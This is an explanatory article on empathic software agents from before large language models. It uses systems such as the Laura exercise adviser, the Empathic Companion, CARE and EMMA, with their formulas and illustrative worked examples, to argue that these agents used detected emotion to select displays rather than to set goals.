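# Empathy as output selection rather than motivation in agents built before large language models

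## What an empathic agent is

An empathic agent is a computer program or robot that responds in a way that fits another's emotional situation. From the 1990s to the early 2020s, researchers built such agents as tutors, health advisers, game characters and companions, often with an animated face or a robot body. *Towards Caring Machines* (Bickmore and Picard, 2004) describes a typical one, an animated exercise adviser named Laura that people talked to on their home computers for ten minutes a day. When a user reported feeling too unwell to exercise, the program gave Laura a concerned face and had her say that she was sorry to hear it. The session then moved on to its usual business of exercise.

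The program used the user's bad day to pick a sentence and a facial expression, but this doesn't show whether the bad day also changed what the program was trying to achieve. Output selection means using a detected emotion to pick a response while the agent's goals stay the same. A motivation is a state that sets what the agent tries to achieve, so that the agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on that outcome. For programs like Laura, the question is whether a person's distress ever became a motivation or only selected their output.

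Bickmore and Picard distinguished authentic caring from interface behaviours that produce the perception of caring, and said that they were working on the second. In their experiment, thirty-three people spent a month with the caring Laura, and twenty-seven spent it with a version that delivered identical health content without any of the caring behaviours. The first group agreed more strongly that Laura was "genuinely concerned about my welfare", and 69% of them chose the sentimental farewell on the last day, against 35% of the others. The display worked on people, although one participant recognised that Laura's replies were scripted, saying "I plugged in a number and she had a script." The designers could remove all the caring behaviours and leave the exercise programme intact, which suggests that the caring was only loosely attached to the rest of the system.

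### The definition and its three stages

*Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, a survey by Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017), gives the standard definition of an empathic agent, which has two senses. In the first, the agent responds emotionally in a way that fits the situation of a user or another agent better than its own. In the second, the agent is built so that people feel for it. FearNot!, a game in which children advised a cartoon victim of bullying, fit the second sense and needed no empathy in the software. From here on, "empathic agent" refers only to the first sense.

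Two more terms come from the same survey. The observer is the one who empathises, and the target is the one whose emotion or situation the observer responds to. Suppose Nadia's colleague Tom comes out of a meeting and tells her that he has lost his job. Nadia is the observer and Tom is the target. In Laura's case, the program was the observer and the person at the keyboard was the target.

Paiva and colleagues divide what happens in the observer into three stages. The first, the empathy mechanism, produces an empathic emotion, which is the observer's own emotional reaction to the target's situation. This emotion can arise through mimicry, as when Nadia's face falls with Tom's and the feedback from her own muscles lowers her mood. It can also arise through role-taking. Nadia can imagine how she would feel if she lost her job or, which is harder, work out how Tom feels, given his mortgage and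 his pride in the work. A program begins this stage by recognising the target's emotion from a face, a voice or signals from the body. Paiva and colleagues also want it to have some understanding of the target's circumstances, because people hide what they feel.

The next stage, modulation, determines how strong the empathic emotion is. The survey groups the factors under the observed emotion, the relationship between the two parties, the situation, and the observer's own condition. Nadia will feel more if Tom is visibly shaken, if he is a friend, if he is standing in front of her, and if she is not exhausted. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer write that without modulation, an observer would live in "permanent emotional turmoil". Builders of agents had given this stage little attention by 2017.

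The last stage, the empathic response, matters most to the question about motives. Paiva and colleagues define it as the process by which the observer expresses the empathic emotion and takes action. This covers both Nadia's stricken face and her afternoon of ringing round for vacancies. But a display (a face, gesture, tone or utterance that communicates an emotional reaction) is very different to build from an attempt to improve someone's situation, and a system's response stage can consist of displays alone. Paiva and colleagues do say that agents must also be able to act to change the other's state. They also report that most existing systems expressed themselves through verbal and nonverbal behaviour, and they describe the builder's problem as finding the processes "needed for agents to be perceived as empathic". The Empathic Companion of 2005, a character that responded to users' emotions,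 belongs to this tradition.

The survey distinguishes empathy from mere adaptation to a user because empathy involves an affective response by the system itself. A tutoring program that sets easier exercises for a struggling pupil therefore need not count as empathic, even though it does something about the difficulty. A robot that quickly mirrors the pupil's frown can count, even if it stores no information about the pupil.

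Yalçın and DiPaola (2019), in *Modeling Empathy*, objected to the three-stage scheme on different grounds. They pointed out that its first stage mixes low-level perception with high-level reasoning, and proposed sorting the field by emotional communication, emotion regulation and cognitive mechanisms. The complaint is fair, and their scheme is tidier for comparing how systems work inside, but none of its three categories is for the agent's motivation.

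### Four terms from psychology

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Psychologists have never agreed on a definition, and much of the disagreement is about which of several distinct states to call empathy. Four of these states matter for artificial agents, and Nadia can be in any of them.

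Cognitive empathy is representing what another feels. Nadia grasps that Tom is frightened about money and ashamed to be seen crying. Affective empathy is having one's own state changed by what another feels. Nadia's stomach turns over and her mood changes. Enz, Zoll and colleagues define the two similarly in *Concepts and Evaluation of Psychological Models of Empathy*, as the observer's understanding of the target's internal state and the observer's emotional reaction to it. Cognitive empathy can occur without affective empathy. Yalçın and DiPaola cite psychopathy, in which people can take another's perspective without sharing the emotion.

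Both have simple counterparts in software. For cognitive empathy, a program needs a variable that represents the target's emotion. For affective empathy, it also needs a variable for its own emotion that changes when the first one does. In the simplest method that Enz and colleagues sketch, the agent takes another agent's emotional parameters, scales them down by an attenuation factor, and blends them with its own. This implements affective empathy in a few lines of code, but it doesn't determine what the agent does next.

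The other two terms divide the observer's feelings by whom they are about. *The Nature of Empathy* treats this distinction as separate from the one between cognitive and affective empathy, which makes sense because Nadia feels both states. Personal distress is self-directed discomfort at another's suffering, while empathic concern is other-directed feeling whose aim is that the suffering should end. *Distress and empathy* (1987), by the psychologist Daniel Batson with Jim Fultz and Patricia Schoenrade, associates personal distress with the words "alarmed", "upset", "worried" and "troubled", and empathic concern with "sympathetic", "moved", "compassionate" and "tender".

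Personal distress and empathic concern may look identical to an observer. If Nadia is in personal distress, she wants her own horrible feeling to stop. Comforting Tom until he cheers up would stop it, and going to lunch early might too. If she feels empathic concern, she wants Tom to feel better, and leaving for lunch wouldn't help him. The textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes an experiment by Batson's group that used this difference by testing whether it mattered that people could easily leave the scene.

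Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, distinguishes empathic concern, an emotion felt for someone in need, from altruistic motivation, "a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing the other's welfare". His empathy-altruism hypothesis is an empirical claim that the first produces the second in humans. The philosopher Alison Denham notes that his findings have met with many challenges, though many people take them to support the hypothesis. The distinction matters to a designer however that dispute is resolved, because even if evolution or upbringing links the feeling to the motive in people, programming the feeling into an agent does not also give it the motive.

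Paiva and colleagues acknowledge this in their survey, writing that "empathy per se is not enough to induce prosocial behavior" and that personal distress can motivate avoidance and withdrawal as well as help. Zaki (2016) instead counts prosocial motivation as a third component of empathy, alongside understanding another's state and sharing it. On either account, the motive to help is additional to the empathic emotion. A program that faithfully reproduced human empathy only up to that emotion would stop at the point where Nadia feels terrible for Tom but has not yet done anything.

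### Appraisal, plans and utilities

Most systems that computed an emotion, rather than only recognising one, relied on appraisal, which is the evaluation of an event against someone's goals and standards. The appraisal determines the type and intensity of the emotion. Scherer (1997) summarises the underlying theories as holding that the nature of a person's emotional reaction depends on their own evaluation of what has happened. The same round of redundancies can therefore produce fear in Tom and relief in the finance director.

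The version that programmers adopted most often is the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, who presented it in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). It sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, to someone's responsibility for an event, or to an object. The emotions an empathic agent needs are the reactions to events that affect other people. The one-line definitions in *EMOTION CATEGORIES* (Elliott, 2021) distinguish these emotions by whether the event is good or bad for the other person and whether the observer is pleased or displeased about it.

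| | Observer is pleased | Observer is displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Event is desirable for the other | happy-for | resentment |
| Event is undesirable for the other | gloating | sorry-for (also called pity) |

If Nadia likes Tom, she is sorry for him, but if she has wanted his job for years, she may gloat. To gloat, she has to appraise the event from his side as accurately as a friend would. Understanding what an event means for someone therefore does not determine whether the observer will feel sorry or gloat. In the OCC model, the strength of the feeling depends on how bad the event is for the other person, how much the observer likes them, whether they deserved it, and what the event means for the observer.

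The model suited computers because Ortony and colleagues distinguish emotions by how a person construes the situation, rather than by bodily feelings, facial expressions or emotion-related behaviour. A program has no bodily feelings, but it can hold a list of goals and check events against it. However, the model classifies an emotion by what leads up to it, so it represents being sorry for Tom as a label with a number attached. A programmer who wants the label to make the agent do something has to write that part separately.

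Many of these emotional characters used a belief-desire-intention design, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. A belief-desire-intention agent has beliefs about the world, desires (states of affairs it would like to bring about) and intentions (desires it has committed to, with plans for achieving them). It updates its beliefs, decides which desires to pursue and carries out the plans. Such an agent can believe indefinitely that Tom is miserable, and that belief can even trigger a sympathetic remark, without the agent ever wanting Tom to be all right again.

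Other programs made their choices with a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes that the program tries to maximise. For each action *a* available to it, the program multiplies the utility *U* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

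Another's distress can enter this sum through the probabilities or the utilities. In the first case, a sales program might estimate that an upset customer is less likely to buy unless it first offers some sympathy, so it offers sympathy to make the sale. In the second, the utility function ranks outcomes partly by how the customer is doing, which gives the program a reason to act on the distress even when there is nothing to sell.

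## Choosing a display or an utterance from a detected emotion

A program that selects outputs treats the user's emotion as one input to a function. Let *e* be the emotion that the program has detected, *c* whatever else it has recorded about the situation, and *R* the stock of faces, gestures and sentences that it can produce. The program computes

*r* = *f*(*e*, *c*), where *r* is a member of *R*

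and then shows or speaks *r*. A programmer can write *f* by hand as a set of rules, train it as a classifier on examples, or build it as a decision procedure that scores every response in *R* and takes the best one. In each case a different *e* can change *r*, while the agent's goals stay the same for every value of *e*. One way to check is to run the program twice, once with a calm user and once with a distressed one, keep everything else equal, and compare what the program goes on to do. If the two runs differ only in the faces and sentences, the emotion has selected an output and nothing more.

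The selected response can be useful as well as polite. A tutoring program with the rule "if the pupil is frustrated, show a hint" is also selecting an output. It would keep showing hints even if they made pupils more frustrated, because the rule contains no estimate of what a hint will do.

### The Empathic Companion

Helmut Prendinger and Mitsuru Ishizuka's Empathic Companion (2005) is a good system to examine because it had live sensors, a probabilistic model of the user's emotion and an explicit utility function. It was an animated character that accompanied a person through a simulated job interview. A second character, the interviewer, asked the questions, and the companion commented on how the user seemed to be reacting.

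The system read two signals from the user's body. Skin conductance measures how well the skin carries a small current, and it rises with arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Electromyography measures a muscle's electrical activity, and the designers used raised activity as a sign of negative feeling. The program averaged each signal over five seconds and compared it with the user's baseline. It classed skin conductance as high at 15 to 30% above baseline and very high at more than 30% above, and muscle activity as high at more than three times baseline.

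The program used these categories to infer two quantities, arousal and valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant), which together place an emotion on a two-dimensional map. A highly aroused person is probably frustrated or afraid if the feeling is unpleasant, and probably excited if it is pleasant. *The use of affective and attentive cues in an empathic computer-based companion* (Bee, André and colleagues, 2010) describes the calculation as a probabilistic model (a Bayesian network) that took in both the user's physiological state and answers to the interviewer.

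The designers extended this into a decision network, which is a Bayesian network with the addition of a choice for the agent to make and a utility function to rank the options. The agent had four possible actions. According to Paiva and colleagues, it showed empathy to a user with high arousal and negative valence, encouraged a user who was not aroused, and congratulated a user with high arousal and positive valence. The fourth action was to ignore the emotion and carry on. The network also had a switch that made the companion supportive or non-supportive, so the same readings could lead to sympathy in one setting but not the other.

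### A worked example with invented readings

Suppose Tom, who lost his job in the earlier example, is practising for interviews with such a companion. The five-second window, the thresholds and the four actions below come from the real system, but all the readings, probabilities, utilities and sentences are invented. The example leaves out the user's answers, which the real network also used.

The interviewer asks Tom why he left his last position. His baseline skin conductance is 4.0 microsiemens, and over the next five seconds the sensor reads 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The mean is 5.0, 25% above baseline, so the program classes it as high. His muscle activity has a five-second mean of 17 microvolts, 3.4 times its baseline of 5, so the program classes that as high too. The network combines the two and gives a probability of 0.8 that Tom is aroused and feeling bad, 0.1 that he is not aroused,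 and 0.1 that he is aroused and feeling good.

When the companion is set to supportive, the program looks up the value of each action in each of these states and calculates that action's expected utility.

| Action | Aroused, feeling bad (0.8) | Not aroused (0.1) | Aroused, feeling good (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show empathy | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Encourage | 4 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 |
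| Congratulate | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Ignore | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |

Showing empathy has the highest total, so the program takes a sentence from that category. The character looks concerned and says, "I'm sorry, that seems to have been an unpleasant question." The interviewer then asks the next question.

The cut-offs matter a good deal in a scheme like this. If Tom's muscle activity had averaged 14 microvolts, three lower than it did, it would have been 2.8 times baseline and would no longer have counted as high. If the network had then given a probability of 0.7 to Tom feeling good, 0.2 to his feeling bad and 0.1 to his not being aroused, congratulating him would have scored 7.3 and showing empathy 2.2, so the companion would have congratulated him.

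### Where the utility sits

The detected emotion changed only the companion's remarks during the interview. It did not affect the interviewer's questions, the scoring, or the companion's own aims. The companion could not call a break or ask the interviewer to change the subject, and a distressed user otherwise went through the same interview as a relaxed one.

The utility function is the one part of the design that might seem to contradict this. The previous section described a program that ranks outcomes partly by how a customer is doing, and here is a program that maximises a utility and has a person's emotion in its calculations. But it matters what the numbers attach to. Prendinger and Ishizuka set the utility to favour empathic responses. In the worked example, the 10 in the first row is the value of showing empathy to someone who is aroused and feeling bad. The calculation is

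EU(*a*) = Σ P(*e* | readings) × U(*a*, *e*)

where *a* is the action and *e* is the emotion the user has *now*. The sum contains no term for how the user feels afterwards. A companion that ranked the user's later state would need the expected-utility formula from the previous section, with the user's state *s* after the action as the outcome:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, readings) × U(*s*)

The Empathic Companion's utility was set to favour empathic responses. It ranked the responses themselves, and the user's emotion determined which one fit. To rank them by their effect on people, the program would have needed an estimate of each remark's effect, which the utility did not supply.

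A user might find it humiliating when a cartoon character notices that she is nervous, so that every sympathetic remark makes her more tense. A program with a utility over her later state and a reasonable model of her would learn to leave her alone. Under the first formula, however, her rising skin conductance makes "aroused and feeling bad" more probable, which raises the score of showing empathy, so the program makes another sympathetic remark.

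The system's designers hoped that sympathy would lower stress, and the utilities seem to record that hope. But the designers made this prediction in advance and wrote its conclusion into the network, where no later reading could correct it. If maximising any utility counts as having a goal, then the companion's goal was to make fitting remarks.

Bee and colleagues distinguished three forms of empathy while building Alfred, a virtual butler that responded to the user's voice with facial expressions. In parallel empathy, the agent shows the same emotion as the user. In reactive empathy, it shows a different but suitable emotion, such as pity for someone who is gloomy. In deliberate empathy, it tries to change how the user feels. For example, if a student is afraid of failing an exam, the agent considers saying that the student is well prepared. It then uses a model of the student's emotions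 to predict that this would reduce the fear by making failure seem less likely.

Showing empathy to change the user's state is a choice by expected effect, and it would fit the second formula. Bee and colleagues wrote that their approach suited parallel empathy and simple reactive empathy, but that empathy intended to change the user's state "requires further work". This is hard because the agent usually has to understand why the user feels bad. Alfred analysed the sound of the user's voice and the direction of the user's gaze, which could suggest that a student was afraid but could hardly reveal that an exam was the reason. Bee and colleagues proposed that an agent choose which form of empathy to show according to the personality it was meant to portray. An agreeable character would show parallel empathy more often than a disagreeable one.

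### How the companion's results grew in the retelling

The builders compared a version of the companion that gave empathic feedback with one that did not, measuring users' skin conductance and heart rate. They reported no overall positive effect, but found a suggestive one only while users were listening to the interviewer's question. In a later reanalysis, also from 2005, they acknowledged that the earlier results had not been significant and concluded that empathic feedback "may reduce user arousal" while people hear the questions.

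This is modest evidence, because an interview can be divided into several phases, and the more phases one examines, the likelier it is that one of them shows a difference by chance. The effect in that phase could still be real, since someone who has come to expect a kind word afterwards may find the next question less threatening. The natural next step would have been to predict the effect in that phase and then test for it in a new experiment.

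Later writers were more confident about the companion's effect. In 2008 the designers of another empathic system, described below, wrote that the companion's feedback had "successfully reduced the user's arousal". Paiva and colleagues, in their 2017 survey, list the companion among the systems that had led to "reduced stress", and say that arousal and stress were "significantly reduced" when users received a question. They do not mention the null result for the interview as a whole, so a reader who knew the companion only from the survey would think it a clear success.

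Even a clear success would not have shown that the companion chose its sentences for their calming effect, because a kind sentence can calm someone even when the program has simply looked it up in a table.

### An apology for a deliberate delay

Two years earlier, the same research group, Mori, Prendinger and colleagues, had run a cleaner experiment, reported in *Using Bio-signals to Track the Effects of a Character-based Interface*. Twenty male students played a mental arithmetic game hosted by an animated character called Shima. The game showed five numbers one after another. The student added them up, subtracted one of the first four, and picked the answer from a menu. Each student received 1,000 yen, and the one with the best score, based on accuracy and speed, received another 5,000 yen.

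In six of the thirty questions, the experimenters made the game stall for 6 to 14 seconds before the fifth number appeared. They had warned the students that the interface was a prototype and might have bugs. The stalls threatened the students' chance of a fast score. As intended, skin conductance rose during the delays in all eighteen students whose data the experimenters kept.

Ten students played an affective version of the game. Shima smiled at right answers and drooped his shoulders at wrong ones. After each delayed question, he made a gesture that Japanese people recognise as an apology and said, in translation, "I apologize that there was a delay in posing the question." The other ten students played a version in which he said only "right" or "wrong" and never mentioned the delays.

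The apology seemed to help. Between the delay and the character's reaction to it, average skin conductance fell by 0.14 in the affective group and rose by 0.08 in the non-affective group. The difference was significant (t(16) = −2.47, p = 0.025) after the experimenters excluded two students from the non-affective group for extreme values. Shima's happy and sad reactions to the answers themselves had no significant effect on skin conductance (p = 0.099), and the two groups scored almost identically, with 28.5 and 28.4 correct answers out of thirty.

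The questionnaire showed no significant differences either. On a ten-point scale, students in the affective group rated their frustration with the delays at 4.2, compared with 5.2 in the other group. They also rated the quiz as less difficult, at 5.4 compared with 7.5. That difference was not significant (p = 0.1), but Mori and colleagues listed a positive effect on perceived difficulty among their main results.

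The result for the apology is promising but tentative, because one group had ten people and the other eight. The students who heard the apology also had a character who reacted warmly throughout. After each delay they heard an extra sentence while the other group heard nothing, so the calming effect might have come from the apology's content or simply from some acknowledgement of the delay. The experimenters had hoped to measure valence as well, but the blood-flow sensor was so sensitive to movement that it gave usable data for only six of the twenty students. The finding is therefore about arousal, and skin conductance alone does not show whether a student has stopped being annoyed or has lost interest.

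Shima was technically simpler than the later companion. The program did not use the students' emotions to choose what he would say, so in the notation above, *f* depended on *c* alone. He apologised because a delay had occurred, and the sensors only let the experimenters see what happened next. The apology also had no effect on later delays. A person who controlled the game and was sorry about the delays in the ordinary sense would have stopped causing them.

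Mori and colleagues ended their report by describing the system they were building next, a job interview with two characters. One would ask the questions, and the other would respond to the user's emotional state in real time. They thought the second character could either mirror the user's emotion or be "a companion with a calming effect".

### Mirroring the emotion in a voice

In 2006, Frank Hegel and colleagues had a humanlike robot mirror the user's emotion, which is about the simplest mapping a designer can choose. The robot classified the emotion from the intonation of the user's speech and showed the same emotion on its face, so a sad voice produced a sad face. It used no utility function and needed no information about what had caused the emotion.

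Paiva and colleagues report that people who spoke with this robot judged its responses more appropriate to the social situation than did people who spoke with a version that showed no emotional expressions. Appropriateness is a sensible measure if the aim is a pleasant conversation partner, but it is a judgement about the robot's face. A person could give the face the highest rating and still feel as bad after the conversation as before it.

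A robot that mirrors a user's emotion also depends entirely on detecting that emotion correctly. Bee and colleagues published accuracy figures for the voice analysis in their butler, Alfred, which also detected emotion from how people speak. On recordings of acted emotions, it was right 83% of the time with seven classes. On spontaneous speech from children talking to a robot dog, it was right 57% of the time with only four. When students recorded their own material and the system had to classify speakers it had not heard before, accuracy with four classes was 41%. A robot that mirrored emotions at that rate would show the wrong face more often than the right one. Errors matter more for mirroring than for a milder reply, because a cheerful face in front of a sad person can look like mockery. Bee and colleagues warned that a user might mistake Alfred's encouraging smile for gloating.

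Other designers had the agent copy the user's movements, so it did not need to identify an emotion. Paiva and colleagues describe a robotic chimpanzee head, built by Laurel Riek's group in 2010, that imitated the user's mouth and head movements. Most people who met it found the interaction more satisfying than people who met a version that did not imitate them. Paiva and colleagues also describe a virtual counsellor for people who drank too much, which Christine Lisetti's group published in 2013. It used decision trees to choose its words and gestures based on the user's facial expression, head movements, smiles and latest answer, and on how positive or negative the last question had been. Users preferred an animated counsellor to reading text, but the differences between the fully empathic counsellor and one with a neutral face were not always clear.

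### Learning which kind of empathy to show

In all of these systems, the designers decided which response suited which emotion. In 2008, McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues tried to learn this choice from users instead, in *Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents*. Psychologists could not tell them when sharing someone's frustration works better than cheering the person up, so they collected examples of both, asked people to rate them, and trained a program called CARE on the ones people liked.

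The study used Crystal Island, a video game about an outbreak of disease at a research station. The player explores the island, talks to its staff and works out which chickens are laying infected eggs. Thirty-five college students each had up to 35 minutes to solve the mystery. Whenever a student approached one of six characters, the character asked how the student was feeling, and the student chose from ten emotions that included boredom, confusion, delight and frustration. The character then replied in a sentence or two. Parallel characters expressed the same emotion as the student, as in "I feel frustrated by this as well". Reactive characters tried to be more motivating, as in "I really feel that you can get it!"

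The student rated the reply by choosing one of four answers, ranging from "That does not help me at all" to "Thanks, I feel a lot better!" The character thanked her, gave her some information about the story or the problem, and asked again how she felt.

CARE's input consisted of the situation in the game (what the student had done, where she had been and whom she had talked to), the emotion she reported, her heart rate and skin conductance, and personal characteristics such as age, gender and scores on questionnaires about empathy and goals. A classifier mapped this input to one of two labels, parallel or reactive. The label determined the kind of sentence a character would say.

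McQuiggan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the well-rated examples and tested them by tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used once to test a classifier trained on the other nine. Always guessing "reactive" would have been right for 52% of the replies with the top rating. A decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no questions, reached 75% with the game situation alone and 87% when it also had the reported emotion. Adding heart rate and skin conductance raised this to 95%, and adding personal characteristics as well raised it to 98%. The tree did just as well with the personal characteristics but no body sensors, so the sensors added nothing once it had the student's age and questionnaire scores.

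An accuracy of 98% is suspiciously high for a question on which psychologists had no settled view. The way the data were split may explain much of it. The set of replies rated 3 or 4 contains 5,768 entries. For 35 students with 35 minutes each, that is one well-rated reply per student roughly every 13 seconds, even though the students also spent time walking around an island. Many entries were probably snapshots of the same conversation. If so, near-copies of the same moment would have landed in both the training and the test data, and a student's age and questionnaire scores would have nearly identified her. Each character also had a fixed type, so information about where the student was and whom she was talking to could reveal the answer. The classifier may have learned to recognize who was talking to whom, which is much easier than learning what kind of empathy a person needs.

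The accuracy figure also measures agreement with past replies that students had liked. McQuiggan and colleagues did not test whether replies chosen by the trained program made new players feel better. They had randomly assigned students to a control or an empathy condition, but they reported no comparison between the two. Paiva and colleagues are therefore generous in saying that the evaluation shows CARE to generate "appropriate empathic behaviour".

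CARE came closer than the Empathic Companion to using the effect on the user. The top rating was "I feel a lot better", so the training examples were replies after which students had reported some relief. The students also reported their emotion before and after each reply, which is close to the data needed to estimate P(*s* | *a*, readings). McQuiggan and colleagues used the ratings to decide which examples to keep, then trained the program to reproduce the kind of reply in them. The trained program produced a label without predicting how the student would feel. The designers of the reactive sentences wrote them to reveal the "character's desire for the user to be in a positive emotional state", but the program had no state corresponding to that desire.

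The most interesting result may be that about half of all the replies got one of the two lower ratings. McQuiggan and colleagues doubted that swapping one kind of empathy for the other would have improved these ratings. They suggested that when students were frustrated or confused, it might be better to give a hint or deal with the obstacle causing the frustration. Their experiment could not test this, because every response was an empathic remark and the characters gave information regardless of what the student had said about her feelings. Nine years later, Paiva and colleagues still reported "little exploration" of what happens when an agent takes action to reduce someone's distress.

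## Agents that compute an emotion of their own but only express it

Designers of more elaborate systems gave the agent an emotion of its own. The program detected or inferred the target's emotion, used it to calculate an empathic emotion for the agent, and chose a response from that second emotion. The programs in the previous section computed *r* = *f*(*e*, *c*). These took two steps:

*m* = *g*(*e*, *c*, *q*)

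*r* = *f*(*m*, *c*)

Here *m* is the agent's empathic emotion and *q* stands for facts about the agent, such as its mood and how much it likes the target. As before, *e* is the target's emotion, *c* is the situation and *r* is the response.

With the extra step, two agents can react differently to the same bad news, and an emotion can linger and fade after the event that caused it. But substituting the first line into the second gives *r* = *f*(*g*(*e*, *c*, *q*), *c*), which is still a function from a detected emotion and some other facts to a response. If only the face and the voice read *m*, the agent selects its output more subtly but has the same goals as before. To find out whether a design went further, we have to check whether any part of the program that forms goals or plans also reads *m*.

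### A failed request in an email program

*An Empathic Virtual Dialog Agent to Improve Human-Machine Interaction* (Ochs, Pelachaud and Sadek, 2008) describes EDAMS, a talking head that answered requests about a person's email. The program inferred the user's emotion from what had happened to her request, without using sensors. Someone who asks for information intends to get it and expects to succeed, so the program recorded that intention and expectation as soon as she asked. If the request then failed, it inferred that she was probably frustrated.

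To find the rules for these inferences, Ochs and her co-authors studied conversations between people and two automated voice services, one about the stock exchange and one about restaurants in Paris. Two annotators marked where users expressed negative emotion. The researchers then combined these findings with Klaus Scherer's descriptions of the circumstances that lead to each emotion.

| What happened to the user's intention | Emotion inferred |
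|---|---|
| It succeeded | satisfaction |
| It failed | frustration |
| It failed, and she knows no other way to achieve it | sadness |
| It failed, and she can try something else | irritation |
| It failed because the agent misunderstood what she wanted | anger |

The conversations contained no positive emotions, so the first rule comes from theory alone.

The agent then took on the same type of emotion as the user. Ochs and colleagues chose this because systems based on the OCC model usually had only two empathic emotions, happy-for and sorry-for, whereas a person can also feel fear or frustration on someone else's behalf. But when a user selected the sentence "No, it is not what I want", the program inferred that she was angry with the agent, so the head looked angry. The designers meant to show the agent's anger at itself, but an angry face doesn't show whom the anger is directed at.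 They conceded that the best expression was unclear and that sadness was another possibility.

The program also calculated the emotion's intensity, which rose with how unexpected the outcome was, how much effort the user had made and how much the outcome mattered to her. The intensity fell with her ability to cope. A "degree of empathy" then adjusted the agent's own emotion. This degree was higher if the agent and the user were similar or had a close relationship, and it also depended on whether she deserved what had happened. The extended model of 2012 also used a degree of empathy, which changed the emotion's base intensity according to liking and deservingness (Boukricha, Wachsmuth and colleagues, *Empathy and its Modulation in a Virtual Human*, 2013).

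In the email program, though, a programmer set in advance the degree of empathy, the importance of each intention, and the user's certainty of achieving it. EDAMS did not compute a separate degree of liking for each user or assess whether a user deserved to lose a message.

The emotion module sent the type and intensity of the emotion it had computed to the talking head, which showed the corresponding expression. There was little research on what empathy looks like, so the designers assumed that sadness for someone else looks like ordinary sadness.

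If the user asked EDAMS to put her in contact with Bobby, and it could neither do this nor find another action that would achieve her intention, the head looked sad. If she asked it to close her mailbox before she had opened it, the head looked frustrated. The second reaction is strange, since the mailbox was already closed, as she wanted. The program seems to have used whether a command could run as a measure of how things were going for the user.

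### Imagining the event as one's own

In *A Process Model of Empathy for Virtual Agents*, Rodrigues, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2015) aimed for a model that designers could use in many settings. They wrote that most designers until then had either programmed specific empathic behaviours or relied on models of a single domain. Their observer and target were both characters in a virtual world. An earlier version of the model appeared in 2009, and Boukricha and colleagues describe how it worked.

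When an event produced a visible sign of emotion in another character, the program passed the sign to an emotion recognition module and the event to a second module. The second module appraised the event as if it had happened to the observer, a step called self-projection. Taverner, Vivancos and Botti (2022), in *e-GenIA3*, add that the self-projection used the OCC model, with predefined rules for how desirable each event was. The program combined the results of the two modules to determine the empathic emotion.

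Suppose Nadia and Tom are characters in such a world. Tom loses his job and looks frightened. Nadia's recognition module returns fear. Her self-projection module applies her own rules to the loss of a job to determine what she would feel, and also returns fear. The closer the two emotions are, the higher a factor called similarity is. The program averages similarity with the affective link, which represents how much Nadia likes Tom, and a higher average makes her empathic emotion more intense. Her mood also affects the intensity, as it does for any other emotion. Her personality consists of thresholds that make her more or less resistant to particular emotions.

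The similarity factor would be a poor guide to who needs help. If Nadia has plenty of savings and dislikes her job, her self-projection might return relief. This differs sharply from Tom's fear, so similarity falls and she feels less for him. But Tom is just as frightened as before, and Nadia probably needs to make more effort to understand him because she would have been glad to leave. The factor may well be realistic, though, since people empathise more easily with those who react as they would.

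In the last step, the empathic emotion triggered what Boukricha and colleagues call a "situation-appropriate action". That action could be more than a facial expression, so the model is harder to classify than the email program.

### EMMA's mimicry and her emotion space

In *Modeling Empathy for a Virtual Human*, Boukricha and Wachsmuth (2011) described EMMA (Empathic MultiModal Agent), a virtual human that talked with a human partner and a second virtual human, MAX. The partner could compliment or insult either virtual human, and EMMA empathised with MAX.

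She recognised his emotions through a form of internal mimicry. Her face could make 44 movements based on action units, the basic movements psychologists use to describe facial expressions. To learn what these movements conveyed, the researchers generated 3,517 random expressions and had 353 people rate them for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Dominance distinguishes emotions in which someone feels in control, such as anger, from submissive ones, such as fear. The ratings linked each movement to positions in a space with these three dimensions, usually called PAD space.

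When EMMA perceived MAX's face, the program worked out which of her own facial movements would produce the same expression and calculated that expression's position in PAD space. It used this position to represent MAX's emotion, and could also label the emotion with a category, such as "annoyed". The program created an empathic emotion only if MAX's emotion had shifted by more than a set threshold within a short time or was strong enough.

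EMMA's mood and her relationship with MAX then modified the empathic emotion:

empEmot,mod = ownEmot + (empEmot − ownEmot) × (Σ *pᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*)

Here ownEmot is EMMA's current emotional state, empEmot is the emotion she has picked up from MAX, and empEmot,mod is the modified version. Each *pᵢ* is a factor between 0 and 1, such as how much she likes MAX or how familiar he is, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The fraction is the weighted average of these factors, and it determines how far EMMA moves along a straight line from her own state (at 0) to MAX's emotion (at 1).

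In the models of Rodrigues and Ochs, modulation changed only the intensity of the emotion, but EMMA could also end up with a different type. The psychologist Martin Hoffman had argued that an empathic response need not match the other person's feeling so long as it is compatible with their situation. Boukricha and colleagues implemented this by putting a box around each emotion in PAD space. If EMMA's modified emotion fell inside the box around MAX's emotion, she expressed it. If it fell outside, the program suppressed it and set her degree of empathy to 0. Inside the box, the degree of empathy was

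degEmp = (1 − ‖empEmot,mod − empEmot‖ / maxDistBox)²

where the numerator is the distance between the two emotions and maxDistBox is the largest distance possible within the box. Differences in pleasure counted for more than differences in arousal, and dominance counted for very little. A higher degree of empathy also made the emotion fade more slowly.

### A worked case with EMMA and MAX

In the 2013 study, a human partner called Lisa told EMMA that she looked pretty, and EMMA became happy. Lisa then told MAX that he looked ugly. He became angry, although EMMA interpreted his expression as annoyance. When EMMA's liking for MAX was set to 0, 0.5 and 1, her degree of empathy was 0, 0.25 and 1, respectively.

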